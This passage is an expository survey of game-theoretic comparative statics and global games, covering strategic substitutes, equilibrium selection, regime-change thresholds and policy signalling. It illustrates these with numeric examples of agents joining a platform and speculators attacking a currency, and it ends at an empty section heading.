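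This contrast is an example of the economist Paul Samuelson's correspondence principle, which links the direction of a response to the stability of the equilibrium. In Echenique's version, any rule for selecting equilibria that varies continuously with the policy but moves in the opposite direction selects only unstable equilibria. A forecaster who solves for an equilibrium and finds that lowering a platform's price reduces its membership should therefore check whether that equilibrium is stable before trusting the forecast.

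Even so, adaptation doesn't always lead to the new highest equilibrium. In the example with three groups, suppose 80 per cent had joined before the cut. The highest equilibrium is now 100 per cent, but a reluctant agent that joined at 80 per cent participation would pay 0.9 for something worth 0.8, so the reluctant agents stay out and participation doesn't change. The forecast that participation will be no lower than before is correct, but a forecast that it will rise from 80 to 100 per cent, as the highest equilibrium does, would be wrong.

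The result depends on agents forming their expectations from past play. If agents instead read the fee cut as a sign that the platform is failing, each may expect the others to leave. Leaving is then the best response, and a full platform could empty after the cut. This is more likely with agents that read the news than with simple learning programs that see only their own rewards. A model update can also stop agents' expectations from following past play.

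### When entry by one agent discourages another

With strategic substitutes, the second step of the argument fails because one agent's increase gives the others a reason to cut back. Suppose two sellers each have an agent that decides whether to enter a market. An agent earns 10 if it enters alone, loses 5 if both enter, and earns 0 if it stays out. The game has two equilibria without randomization, and exactly one agent enters in each.

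There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents randomize. An agent randomizes only if entering and staying out are equally good. If the other agent enters with probability q, entering yields 10(1 − q) − 5q on average, which is zero when q is 2/3. So each agent enters with probability 2/3.

Now a regulator pays the first seller 2 whenever it enters. The first seller then earns 12 if it enters alone and loses 3 if both enter, so it is indifferent when 12(1 − q) − 3q = 0, where q is the probability that the second seller enters. This gives q = 0.8. The second seller's payoffs haven't changed, so it is still indifferent only if the first enters with probability 2/3.

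| In the mixed equilibrium | Before the subsidy | After the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| First seller (subsidized) enters | 67% | 67% |
| Second seller enters | 67% | 80% |
| Both enter | 44% | 53% |
| Neither enters | 11% | 7% |

The subsidy doesn't change how often the seller that receives it enters, but it makes the rival enter more often. The subsidized seller collects 1.33 in subsidy on average, but it is still indifferent between entering and staying out, so its expected profit remains zero. More frequent clashes with its rival offset the subsidy.

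This result is less damaging to the theory than it looks, because with only two players, relabelling the actions can turn substitutes into complements. If "enter" is the higher action for the first seller and "stay out" is the higher action for the second, each seller has more reason to take its higher action when the other does. The extremal equilibria are then the two with a single seller in the market, and the subsidy moves neither. Only the mixed equilibrium moves in the wrong direction, and it is unstable under best-response adjustment. If the first seller enters slightly more often than its equilibrium probability, the second's best response is to stay out, and the first's best response to that is always to enter. McLennan notes that economists generally reject unstable equilibria, including the mixed equilibrium of the "battle of the sexes" coordination game.

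A forecaster who has seen one seller alone in the market can therefore expect no change. But a subsidy above 5 would make entry profitable for the first seller even if the second also entered, so the first would always enter and the second would stay out.

The mixed equilibrium is harder to dismiss if both agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, since before the subsidy neither has a reason to take a different role. Paying only one of them creates a difference they could use to coordinate. That difference might matter more than the amount of the subsidy, 2, but the payoffs don't determine whether the agents would use it.

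### A failure that relabelling cannot repair

Other failures occur even when the only equilibrium is stable. *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2010) studies two firms that choose how much to produce and share a subsidy. For example, if the price is 15 minus total output and each unit costs 6 to make, each firm's best response is half the difference between 9 and its rival's output, so both produce 3.

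Suppose the government pays the first firm 2.4 per unit and the second 0.6. The first then produces 4.4, and the second cuts its output from 3 to 2.6. The second firm's subsidy encourages it to produce more, but the first firm's expansion reduces its output by a larger amount. Relabelling the second firm's actions so that less output counts as a higher action doesn't help, because the policy then pushes the first firm's action up and the second's down, which violates the second condition.

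Roy and Sabarwal find that both firms produce at least as much as before only when each gets between one third and two thirds of the subsidy. Their general test compares the direct and indirect effects in two rounds. The first round is each firm's best response to the old outputs under the new payoffs, and the second is each firm's best response to the first-round outputs. If no firm is below its old output after the second round, there is an equilibrium in which no firm produces less than before. With an even split of 1.5 each, both outputs go from 3 to 3.75 and then to 3.375, so the test succeeds, and each firm produces 3.5 in the new equilibrium. With the uneven split, the second firm's output goes from 3 to 3.3 and then to 2.7, so the test fails.

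The test requires the forecaster to know the best responses. *Comparative statics in strategic form games* (Escobar, 2024) instead gives a condition on payoffs, which is that the policy must outweigh the worst that rivals could do in response. Suppose neither firm in the example can make more than 4 units. A rival that expands from 3 to 4 lowers the profit on an extra unit by 1. A subsidy of at least 1 per unit to each firm therefore guarantees that there is an equilibrium in which neither produces less than before, even if the government divides any additional subsidy unevenly. Under this condition, the direction of the response can be certain for a large policy change but not for a small one.

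Weaker predictions hold without such a condition. In games with strategic substitutes, a policy that encourages everyone's action can't lead to a new equilibrium in which everyone does less. For example, if two competing firms both cut output after their subsidy rose, each would face a smaller rival and a larger subsidy, so both would want to produce more. Monaco and Sabarwal, in *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes*, find that equilibria also don't decrease in games that mix strategic substitutes and complements.

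The total can also be easier to forecast than its parts. In the example, total output rises from 6 to 7 however the government splits the 3 per unit. A regulator that cares only about supply can rely on that increase, but it isn't enough for one that wants both firms to grow.

Neary (2026) proves in *When are complements and substitutes dual?* that, with more than two players, the relabelling trick works only if the players divide into two groups and interact only across the groups, as buyers and sellers might. Three sellers who all compete with each other can't be divided this way, because at least two would be in the same group. Those two would be labelled the same way, so their actions would still be substitutes.

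### Mixed policies, unordered actions and imperfect agents

A policy can also fail the second condition in a game with complements. Suppose the three-group example starts with the original costs and only the enthusiasts on the platform. The operator cuts the cost for the standard group from 0.7 to 0.4, but adds a charge that raises the enthusiasts' net cost from −0.1 to 0.3. Costs fall for three times as many agents as they rise for. But the enthusiasts leave because the platform is worth only 0.2 to them, and the standard group still won't join until participation reaches 40 per cent, so the platform empties.

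*Robust comparative statics for non-monotone shocks in large aggregative games* (Camacho et al., 2018) studies such policies when there are very many agents and each cares about the others only through a total or average. It proves that the lowest and highest equilibrium values of that aggregate still rise if the overall response to the policy is positive, even though some individuals respond negatively. In the example, the overall response at a share of 20 per cent is negative, because a fifth of the agents leave and nobody joins. The operator therefore needs to know who would change their decision at each level of participation, not just how many agents gain or lose.

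Some actions have no natural order. Suppose agents choose between message formats A, B and C, and the operator subsidizes B. If the formats are ordered alphabetically, the subsidy moves users of A up the order and users of C down. The analyst could put B at the top, but then a move from A to C would count as a rise, although the operator subsidizes neither. Even when actions are quantities, the choice of order matters. In Milgrom and Roberts's model of an arms race, the game is supermodular if strategies are ordered by each country's stock of weapons, but not if they are ordered by its yearly investment. Vives and Vravosinos add that most games would count as having complements if the analyst could choose the order after learning the equilibria, but an order chosen that way is of little use for forecasting.

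Finally, agents may not choose best responses. Occasional experiments do limited harm. Milgrom and Roberts discuss learners who keep trying other actions at isolated moments. In a supermodular game with finitely many actions, their play at all other times eventually stays between the extremal equilibria. Persistent small errors can reverse the predicted response when the policy change is also small. On a full platform with identical agents, a cut in the cost from 0.95 to 0.92 raises the gain from staying from 0.05 to 0.08, but agents that tolerate losses of up to 0.1 might still stay before the cut and leave after it. The cut from 0.7 to 0.4 is safer, because an agent would then lose 0.6 by leaving a full platform.

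An agent that takes a low fee as a sign of poor quality could respond in the wrong direction to a fee cut of any size. The theorem would then fail at its first step. Only measurement can show whether a particular language model behaves this way.

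## How do global games turn several equilibria into one threshold?

The bounds and the direction of change don't settle whether an empty platform fills when the operator cuts the cost of joining from 0.7 to 0.4. The theory of global games reaches a single answer by relaxing the assumption of common knowledge. In the joining example, common knowledge means that every agent knows the exact cost, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that, and so on without end. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) instead let a random draw determine the payoffs and gave each player a slightly noisy private observation of them. They showed that with two players and two actions, rational players must play the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise vanishes.

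### Elimination from both ends

Suppose each agent sees a signal x, which is the cost c plus a private error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Before seeing its signal, an agent considers every cost equally likely, so afterwards its best estimate of the cost is x. It also expects the other agents' signals to centre on x, but with a standard deviation of about 0.1, because both its own error and theirs contribute to the difference between signals.

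The argument starts from the dominance regions, where an agent's best action doesn't depend on what the others do. In this game, an agent joins if its signal is below 0 and stays out if its signal is above 1. Iterated elimination of dominated strategies then works inwards from these two regions.

An agent with a signal of 0.95 would join if it expected everyone else to join, but it expects 31 per cent of the others to have signals above 1 and stay out. It therefore expects at most 69 per cent to join, which doesn't cover a cost of 0.95, so it stays out too. The same reasoning rules out joining at any signal above 0.88. Agents with signals slightly below 0.88 then face a larger group that is certain to stay out, so the boundary moves down again. At the other end, an agent with a signal of 0.05 expects at least 31 per cent to join, which more than covers its cost, so it joins.

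| Round of reasoning | Agents join if their signal is below | Agents stay out if their signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 18 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The boundaries converge to 0.5, so the only remaining strategy is to join if the signal is below 0.5 and stay out if it is above. Morris and Shin (2001) give the many-player version of this argument in *Global Games: Theory and Applications* and find the same cut-off for any number of players.

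Negative costs influence agents who are nearly certain that the cost is 0.4 because it is never common knowledge that the cost is positive. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, explain this with errors that have a maximum size. If the maximum is 0.01 and every agent sees 0.40, they all know that the cost is positive. They also all know that the others know it, because no other signal can be below 0.38. But each further step of "everyone knows that everyone knows" requires signals to be another 0.02 higher, and by the 21st step 0.40 is too low. This lack of common knowledge lets the elimination spread from negative costs up to 0.4.

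### The belief of the marginal agent

The value of one half comes from the agent whose signal is exactly at the cut-off. The others join if their signals are lower than its own. The agent can use its signal to estimate the cost, but not its rank among the signals. It is equally likely to have the lowest signal, the highest or any in between, so on average it expects half of the others to join.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors and Φ the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the true cost is c, the share of agents with signals below x is Φ((x − c)/σ). An agent that has seen x believes that (x − c)/σ follows a standard normal distribution. Applying Φ to such a variable gives a uniform distribution on [0, 1], so the agent considers every share equally likely, whatever the value of σ. A more precise signal therefore reduces an agent's uncertainty about the cost, but an agent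 at the cut-off remains just as uncertain about what others will do.

The marginal agent's belief about the share n of others who join is uniform between 0 and 1, so it expects half of them to join. Its expected payoff from joining is therefore 1/2 − c, which is zero at c = 1/2. If payoffs are not linear in n, the whole distribution matters, not just the average. For example, if membership were worth n² instead of n, its expected value would be 1/3, and agents would join at any cost below 1/3. An agent that considered only the average share would value membership at 1/4 and wrongly stay out at costs between 1/4 and 1/3.

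Morris and Shin point out a much simpler way for an agent to find its equilibrium action. The agent estimates the cost from its signal, supposes that the share of others who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and picks the better action. This works even though the supposition is false away from the cut-off, where an agent with a precise signal of 0.4, for example, should be almost sure that the others will join.

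As the noise vanishes, the forecast for the fee cut therefore matches that of risk dominance, with an empty platform at a fee of 0.7 and a full one at 0.4. With errors of 0.07, 0.2 per cent of agents join at the higher fee and 92 per cent at the lower, because some draw misleading signals. When there is very little noise, a cut changes the outcome only if it takes the fee from above one half to below it. A cut from 0.7 to 0.55 leaves the platform empty, while a smaller one from 0.55 to 0.45 fills it.

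At any cost between 0.5 and 1, the platform stays empty even though every agent would gain if all of them joined. An operator who trusts the theory can fill it more cheaply, by lowering the net cost to just below 0.5 instead of below 0.

### When enough attackers can bring down a regime

The same reasoning applies when agents decide whether to join an attack that succeeds only if enough of them join. Morris and Shin (1998) study speculators who sell a currency that a government has promised to hold at a fixed rate. They note that the European exchange rate mechanism was open to such an attack for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. If attacking and not attacking are both equilibria throughout such a period, the theory can't explain why the attack came when it did.

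In a simple version, an agent who attacks a regime gives up k, which is between 0 and 1, and gets 1 if the regime falls. The regime has strength θ and falls if the share of agents attacking is at least θ. If θ is 0 or less, the regime falls even without an attack, so attacking is the best action. If θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone attacks, so an attacker just loses k. If θ is between 0 and 1 and agents know it exactly, "all attack" and "none attack" are both equilibria.

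Now give each agent a signal x = θ plus a normal error with standard deviation σ, again with a flat prior, which means that all strengths were equally likely beforehand. Agents attack if their signal is below some x\*, and the regime falls if its strength is below some θ\*. Two conditions determine these thresholds:

- At strength θ\*, the share attacking is just enough, so Φ((x\* − θ\*)/σ) = θ\*.
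- An agent with signal x\* is indifferent, so its probability that the regime falls equals the cost, or Φ((θ\* − x\*)/σ) = k.

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the two left-hand sides add up to 1, so θ\* + k = 1 and the regime falls if its strength is below 1 − k. This threshold again doesn't depend on the noise. The uniform belief is a quicker way to derive it. An agent that considers all shares equally likely puts the chance of at least θ\* attacking at 1 − θ\*, and setting this equal to k gives the same threshold.

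Raising the cost of an attack from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5. Regimes with strength θ between 0.5 and 0.7 now survive, while weaker ones still fall and stronger ones still survive. If agents knew θ exactly, both equilibria would remain possible at every θ between 0 and 1 after the same policy change.

The 1998 paper's formula for the limit of very small noise contains an error, which Morris and Shin's later survey corrects, crediting the economist Frank Heinemann. The original formula assumes the marginal speculator gives even odds to success and failure, but the correct odds depend on how many attackers the regime can withstand. The correction reverses the 1998 paper's policy conclusion that extra speculative money has no effect on the threshold when signals become very precise. If every attacker's funds double, half as many attackers can bring down a regime of given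 strength, and at k = 0.3 the threshold rises from 0.7 to 1.4.

### From a threshold to a probability of crisis

A forecaster who knows the strength of the regime can now make a point forecast. One who doesn't can forecast the probability of a crisis, which is the probability that the strength is below the threshold. If every strength between 0 and 1 is equally likely, raising k from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the probability of a crisis from 70 per cent to 50 per cent. If the forecaster instead expects a strength of about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability falls from 16 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If the expected strength is 0.4, with the same standard deviation, it falls from almost 100 per cent to 84 per cent.

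These probabilities express uncertainty about the regime, not about which equilibrium the agents will select. Measuring θ better can therefore improve the forecast, though it could not improve the bounds in the undecided markets.

*Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) shows how having a single threshold changes the evaluation of a policy. In its model of a bank run, a depositor who can wait gets a payoff of r − w by leaving money in the bank, where r measures the return on the bank's investments and w is the share of such depositors who withdraw. Withdrawing gives a payoff of 0. When everybody knows r, a run and no run are both possible for any r between 0 and 1. A 10 per cent penalty on early withdrawal moves this range to between about −0.11 and 0.89, so at a return of 0.45 both outcomes remain possible and the penalty seems useless. When depositors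 instead get slightly noisy signals of r, they run if r is below 0.5 without the penalty and below 0.39 with it, so at 0.45 the penalty prevents the run. A 39 per cent penalty would prevent every inefficient run, but would also fall on depositors who need their money early.

A policy that protects individual agents can also make a crisis more likely. In an example from Morris and Shin's survey, lenders decide whether to extend a loan to a project that fails if too many refuse. A loan pays 1 if the project succeeds, and a lender that refuses to extend it collects the collateral instead. More collateral softens the loss from failure but gives each lender more reason to pull out, which raises the failure threshold. With the survey's numbers, the debt is worth about 0.50 with almost no collateral. It is worth only 0.24 with collateral of 0.1, and returns to 0.50 only when collateral reaches 0.5.

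### The direct effect and the multiplier

Szkup (2020), in *Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change*, expresses the effect of a policy change on the threshold as a direct effect times a multiplier. The direct effect is how much the threshold would change if agents reacted to the policy but kept their old beliefs about when the regime will fall. The multiplier accounts for the change in those beliefs, as each agent realizes that the others have become more cautious and becomes more cautious itself, and so on.

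In the simple regime-change model, the multiplier is 1 + φ/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the marginal agent's position. At k = 0.5, φ is about 0.4, so the multiplier is about 5 when σ is 0.1. Raising k by 0.01 then lowers the threshold by 0.002 directly and by 0.01 in total. When σ is 0.01, the multiplier is about 41, and the same increase in k has a direct effect of only about 0.00024, but the total is still 0.01. As the noise vanishes, nearly all of the response comes from what agents expect of each other.

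An operator that tests a higher cost on only a few agents would miss this amplification and could wrongly conclude that the policy hardly works. The formula has the same form as Vives's multiplier for a small change around a stable equilibrium, with a best-response slope of 0.8 when σ is 0.1.

Szkup proves that the multiplier is always greater than 1 and is the same for every parameter of the model. A forecaster can therefore compare direct effects and ignore beliefs when predicting only the direction of the response or which small policy change has the largest effect. The direction is easy to determine if a policy makes attacks less attractive without weakening the regime. If the policy also weakens the regime, the direction can depend on the precision of the signals. The multiplier is also smaller when the incentives are lopsided. With σ at 0.1, it falls from about 5 at k = 0.5 to about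 2 at k = 0.95.

### Where a subsidy does most

When agents differ, an operator with a limited budget has to decide whom to subsidize. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, begin with two agents and a project that succeeds only if both invest. If investing costs the first agent 6 and success brings it 10, it needs to believe that the other will invest with a probability of at least 0.6. If the second agent's cost is 12 and its benefit is 20, it needs the same probability. Joint investment is risk-dominant only if the two required probabilities sum to at most 1, and here they sum to 1.2.

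A subsidy of 2 to the first agent lowers its required probability to 0.4, which is just enough. The same reduction for the second agent would cost 4. Subsidizing the first agent is cheaper because it gains less from success, so each unit of money lowers its required probability by more. Making investment worthwhile for the first agent regardless of what the second does would cost 6 instead of 2.

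With many small agents, the marginal agents in different groups can hold different beliefs about the share that will invest. Sákovics and Steiner prove that the average of these beliefs, weighted by each group's influence on the outcome, is still the uniform distribution. This fixes the average level of optimism, so a subsidy works best when it lets the agents who respond least to others invest with less optimism. In the limit of small noise, the operator should first subsidize the groups with the highest ratio of influence to benefit. A seller whose presence counts three times as much as a buyer's, and who gains half as much from success, is six times as good a target per unit of money. Sákovics and Steiner cite shopping malls, which give large rent discounts to department stores. These stores bring in customers for the other shops but depend little on them.

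In their model, a group's priority for subsidies doesn't depend on its costs, its size or the precision of its signals. Szkup finds that this no longer holds when signals are noisier and agents start with some shared information. The effect of a subsidy can then shrink as the subsidy approaches an agent's full cost, so it can be better to partially subsidize several groups. Which group to subsidize first can also depend on costs and prior expectations.

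### More players and more actions

Agents often choose among more than two actions, such as using a platform heavily, lightly or not at all. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the theory in 2003 to any finite number of players, who may differ from each other and may have many actions. Yildiz sets out the conditions: actions are complements, the lowest and highest actions are each dominant at extreme values of the state, and a better state always strengthens the incentive to choose higher actions. As the noise vanishes, only one strategy survives for each player, and the player's action under it never falls as the signal improves. With three levels of use, there can be two thresholds.

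The proof compares the highest and lowest strategies that survive elimination, each drawn as a curve of actions against signals. It then shifts the lower curve towards worse signals until it lies on or above the higher one and just touches it. Where they touch, both curves prescribe the same action. But the agent on the original lower curve has a better signal than the agent on the higher curve, by the distance of the shift, and it expects others to do at least as much relative to its own signal. It should therefore want a higher action, which is a contradiction unless the distance is zero and the two curves are the same.

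At each value of the state, the surviving actions still form an equilibrium of the game without noise. With many actions, however, the equilibrium selected may depend on the shape of the noise, and assuming a uniform belief no longer always identifies it.

### What the argument assumes

The threshold rests on five assumptions:

- Agents' actions are complements, and a change in the state, such as a lower cost, always makes the higher action more attractive.
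- Both dominance regions are possible, even if they are unlikely.
- Each agent's signal has its own error, and these signals are precise compared with any information that the agents share.
- The agents have common knowledge of how the signals arise and how payoffs depend on the state, though not of the state itself.
- The agents reason their way to the cut-off or learn it.

Half of the forecast can still hold when the second assumption fails. If everyone knows that the operator will never pay agents to join, the net cost may never be negative, so elimination cannot start from the low end. It still spreads down from costs above 1 and rules out joining above one half. Below one half, "none join" is still an equilibrium, and the cut to 0.4 may again have no effect. An operator could make negative costs possible again by convincing agents that it sometimes, even if rarely, subsidizes membership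 heavily.

Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, find that the unique outcome is fairly robust to the agents' uncertainty about each other. They show that it holds for a broader class of signal distributions, when agents are unsure of each other's strategies, and when everyone observes a "sunspot", a public event that doesn't affect payoffs. This implies that an announcement can't bring about an equilibrium just by drawing attention to it, although the result only covers announcements that carry no information about the state.

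Finding the threshold by reasoning alone seems very demanding. In the joining example, it takes about 18 rounds of reasoning to bring both boundaries within 0.01 of one half. If the signals were ten times as precise, it would take about 150, because each round would move the boundaries less. Agents can avoid these rounds by using the uniform belief as a rule of thumb, or they can learn from experience. Because the noisy game has strategic complements and only one equilibrium, Milgrom and Roberts's upper and lower bounds on adaptive learning coincide at that equilibrium.

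But such learners must experience many different costs, including some in the dominance regions, and learn a rule that links signals to actions. A group that has only seen a cost of 0.7 on an empty platform has had no chance to learn where the cut-off is.

Finally, the model does not let agents discuss their signals before acting. Morris and Shin's survey considers two players who can announce their signals first. If each player benefits from the other's investment only when it also invests, then in one equilibrium both report honestly and invest whenever doing so is efficient. In the joining example, two such agents could both join the platform at costs well above one half. If an agent gains from others' participation even when it stays out, it has a reason to exaggerate, and honest reporting breaks down.

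## When does the global-games forecast break down?

The single threshold in the regime-change model depends on agents having little precise information in common. Suppose that, besides its private signal, each agent sees a public signal z, such as an official statistic. It equals the regime's strength θ plus a normal error that is the same for everyone. Let σ be the standard deviation of the private errors and τ that of the public error. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, restate a result of Morris and Shin: there is one equilibrium for every value of the public signal if and only if

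σ ≤ τ²√(2π).

With public noise of 0.2, private noise must be at most about 0.10 for the forecast to hold. With public noise of 0.1, the limit falls to about 0.025, because it is proportional to the square of the public noise.

The condition comes from the same two requirements as before: the attack is just large enough at the threshold θ\*, and the marginal agent is indifferent. With k as the cost of attacking, they combine into

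Φ⁻¹(θ\*) = (σ/τ²)(θ\* − z) + √(1 + σ²/τ²) Φ⁻¹(1 − k).

Plotted against θ\*, the left side is a curve whose slope is never below √(2π), and the right side is a straight line with slope σ/τ². They cross once if the line is flatter than the curve everywhere, but can cross three times if the line is steeper than the flattest part of the curve. The table gives the solutions for k = 0.5 and public noise of 0.2.

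| Private noise | Threshold if z = 0.3 | Threshold if z = 0.5 | Threshold if z = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.01, 0.50 or 0.99 | 0.00 |

With private noise of 0.2, there are three equilibria whenever the public signal is between about 0.36 and 0.64. The lowest and highest thresholds are almost as far apart as they would be if everyone knew θ exactly. The public signal also matters when the equilibrium is unique. With private noise of 0.05, lowering the public signal from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.68, so a forecaster who ignored it would fail to predict the fall of many regimes. Agents largely disregard the public signal only when their private signals are very precise.

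The effect of a policy change also becomes harder to forecast. With private noise of 0.2 and a public signal of 0.5, raising the cost of attacking from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the highest threshold only from 0.99 to 0.98, and the lowest stays close to 0. The policy has almost no effect unless agents switch equilibrium. But if the cost rises above about 0.70, only the lowest threshold remains, and the forecast is a single point again.

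### Prices and activity counts

Angeletos and Werning show that more precise private information can fail to restore uniqueness when the public signal is a market price. In their model, agents first trade an asset whose return depends on θ. Agents with more precise signals trade more aggressively on them, so the price reflects θ more closely. The noise in the price is proportional to the square of the private noise.

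Suppose private noise of 0.1 produces price noise of 0.2, which just satisfies the condition for uniqueness. Halving private noise to 0.05 cuts price noise to a quarter of its old level, 0.05, and makes agents better at predicting each other. Uniqueness now requires private noise of at most about 0.006, so there are several equilibria.

A published count of what others are doing has a similar effect. Angeletos and Werning replace the price with a noisy public signal of the size of the attack, and again find several equilibria when either kind of noise is small. A rule that makes a platform publish its membership every hour could therefore remove the single threshold. The model simplifies by letting agents respond to a count of actions being taken at the same moment, but Angeletos and Werning report similar results when some agents move first and others watch.

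How strongly this counts against the theory depends on the market. If the asset's return is only loosely related to θ, some noise remains in the price no matter how precise the private signals are, and the equilibrium is again unique when private noise is small enough. But more precise private signals still make public information more precise, which can produce several equilibria at intermediate levels of noise.

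### When the policy is itself a signal

So far, the cost of attacking has changed for reasons unrelated to the regime's strength. But a central bank that raises interest rates to defend its currency may reveal that it is worried. In *Signaling in a Global Game*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006) study a policymaker who learns the regime's strength, θ, and then decides whether to pay to raise the cost of attacking. Agents see the policy and their private signals before they act. This game has many equilibria, whereas the equilibrium would be unique if the policymaker had to set the policy before learning θ.

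For example, suppose attacking costs an agent 0.5, and the policymaker can intervene to raise that cost by 0.1, at a cost to itself of 0.2. If the regime survives, the policymaker gets the regime's strength, θ, minus the share of agents attacking. The noise in agents' private signals is 0.05. In one equilibrium, agents ignore the policy. Intervening would then be wasteful, so no policymaker does it, and every regime with θ below 0.5 falls.

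In another equilibrium, agents stop attacking if they see the cost of attacking rise to 0.6. A policymaker with strength below 0.2 doesn't intervene, because the regime is worth less to it than the 0.2 cost of intervening. Between 0.20 and about 0.28, intervening is worthwhile. Above 0.28, so few agents attack anyway that intervening isn't worth the cost. In this equilibrium, regimes fall only if their strength is below 0.2. Other equilibria have the same form with a different level of intervention, and the strength below which regimes fall can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

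A regime with strength θ = 0.4 falls in the first equilibrium and survives in the second, even though its policymaker does nothing in either. The outcomes differ because agents' expectations differ. In the second equilibrium, agents expect the policymaker to intervene if θ is between 0.20 and 0.28, so when they see no intervention, they infer that θ is outside that range. An agent whose own signal is near 0.4 can practically rule out values below 0.20, so it doesn't attack.

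Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because agents' expectations determine both the outcome and the best policy. Making the policy harder to observe doesn't reliably prevent the trap, because they find several equilibria even when each agent sees the policy with its own small error. They also find several equilibria when the policy is expensive but has no direct effect on agents' payoffs.

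### Predictions that hold in every equilibrium

Multiple equilibria do not leave the forecaster with nothing. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, eliminate strategies that can't be part of any equilibrium, of the policymaker as well as of the agents. They then let an arbitrary sunspot select among the equilibria and ask what an outside observer could still predict. Four predictions hold whatever the selection rule:

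- Weaker regimes are at least as likely to fall as stronger ones.
- Policymakers intervene only at intermediate strengths, not when the regime is very weak or very strong.
- Intervention becomes rarer as agents' private signals improve, and its probability goes to zero as the noise vanishes.
- A policymaker that commits to a policy before learning θ can guarantee a unique equilibrium. Only one that expects to be strong can prefer to do so, since weak policymakers are always better off with the option to intervene.

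The first prediction is about probabilities. If a sunspot selects each of the two equilibria in the example half the time, a regime with strength 0.1 always falls, one with strength 0.4 falls half the time, and one with strength 0.6 never falls. The same example also illustrates the third prediction. When private noise drops from 0.05 to 0.01, the range in which policymakers intervene shrinks from 0.20–0.28 to 0.20–0.22.

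These predictions are weaker than a single threshold but stronger than the bounds from complete information, where, as Angeletos and Pavan put it, "almost anything goes". But they require assumptions about the policymaker, including that a stronger policymaker gains more from an intervention that saves the regime.

*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) compares equilibria with different levels of intervention. A more aggressive intervention never makes the policymaker better off when private signals are precise. When they are noisy, it hurts the policymakers that intervene, because their intervention costs more, but helps somewhat stronger ones, which face a smaller attack without intervening. If attacking normally costs 0.5, "noisy" means that private errors can exceed 0.5 in either direction, which is half the range of strengths at which coordination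 matters. The benefit therefore seems to require very poorly informed agents.

### Defence that nobody sees

Secret policies can produce several equilibria, just as visible ones can. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) shows this with a model in which a large investor can pay to support a currency at the same moment as small traders decide whether to attack it. The traders don't see the investor's choice, so it can't signal anything.

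The investor pays to defend the currency only if doing so is likely to prevent a collapse, so it defends at intermediate signals, when the currency is neither beyond saving nor safe without help. If traders attack only at very low signals, the investor defends over a wide range, which discourages traders from attacking at higher signals. If traders do attack at higher signals, the range in which the investor would be decisive narrows until defending isn't worth the cost, and without a defender those attacks are worthwhile.

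For one set of parameters, a computer-assisted proof shows that there are exactly three cut-off equilibria. Traders attack at signals below about −0.94 or −0.56 in the two with active defence, and below about −0.41 in the one without. All three survive small changes in the parameters. But an attack in this example costs 0.919 for a possible gain of 1, and the paper doesn't establish how common such cases are. The paper also shows that if defending costs more than the highest possible chance of being decisive (0.926 in the example), the investor never acts and the equilibrium is unique.

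### When the shape of the noise matters

The shape of the noise can affect which equilibrium global games select when there are many actions or when players differ. The forecaster rarely knows whether the noise is normal, uniform or something else. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, collect what is known about games with strategic complements.

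| Game | Does the shape of the noise ever matter? |
|---|---|
| Identical players, two actions, any number of players | No |
| Two identical players, three actions | No |
| Two identical players, four actions | It can |
| Three identical players, three actions | It can |
| Two different players, one of whom has only two actions | No |
| Two different players, three actions each | It can |
| Three or more different players, two actions each | It can |

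The joining example is safe when agents are identical, but it may not be when there are several kinds of agent or when agents can choose between light and heavy use of the platform. Even in the vulnerable games, the choice of equilibrium doesn't depend on what agents believed before their signals, provided the signals are precise enough. It also doesn't depend on which part of the payoffs is uncertain, so the forecaster can treat either the cost or the benefit of joining as the unknown state and get the same answer.

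Basteck and colleagues also give two tests that can rule out dependence on the noise. The first uses the minimum probability each player must assign to the others playing their part in an equilibrium before it would play its own. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, that equilibrium is selected under any noise. The second test splits a game into smaller ones and checks that their selections all point to the same outcome.

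In their example of the second test, three lenders can each refuse to lend, which pays 1, or make an unsecured loan. The loan pays 0 if neither of the others lends, 2/3 if one does and 2 if both do. A lender that considers these cases equally likely expects 0.89 from an unsecured loan, less than the 1 from refusing, so nobody lends. The borrower then adds a third option, a loan with collateral.

| Support from the other two lenders | No loan | Secured loan | Unsecured loan |
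|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Partial | 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Full | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |

Two secured loans from the other two lenders count as partial support, and one secured plus one unsecured loan counts as full support. In the smaller game where lenders choose between no loan and a secured loan, the secured loan has the higher expected payoff, at 1.11. In the game where they choose between secured and unsecured loans, unsecured loans have an expected payoff of 1.56, against 1.44 for secured loans. Together, these results imply that all three lenders make unsecured loans, whatever the distribution of the noise. Adding the secured loan changes the outcome even though nobody uses it. An operator that judged new rules by take-up would conclude that this one had failed.

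### Beliefs that can select any outcome

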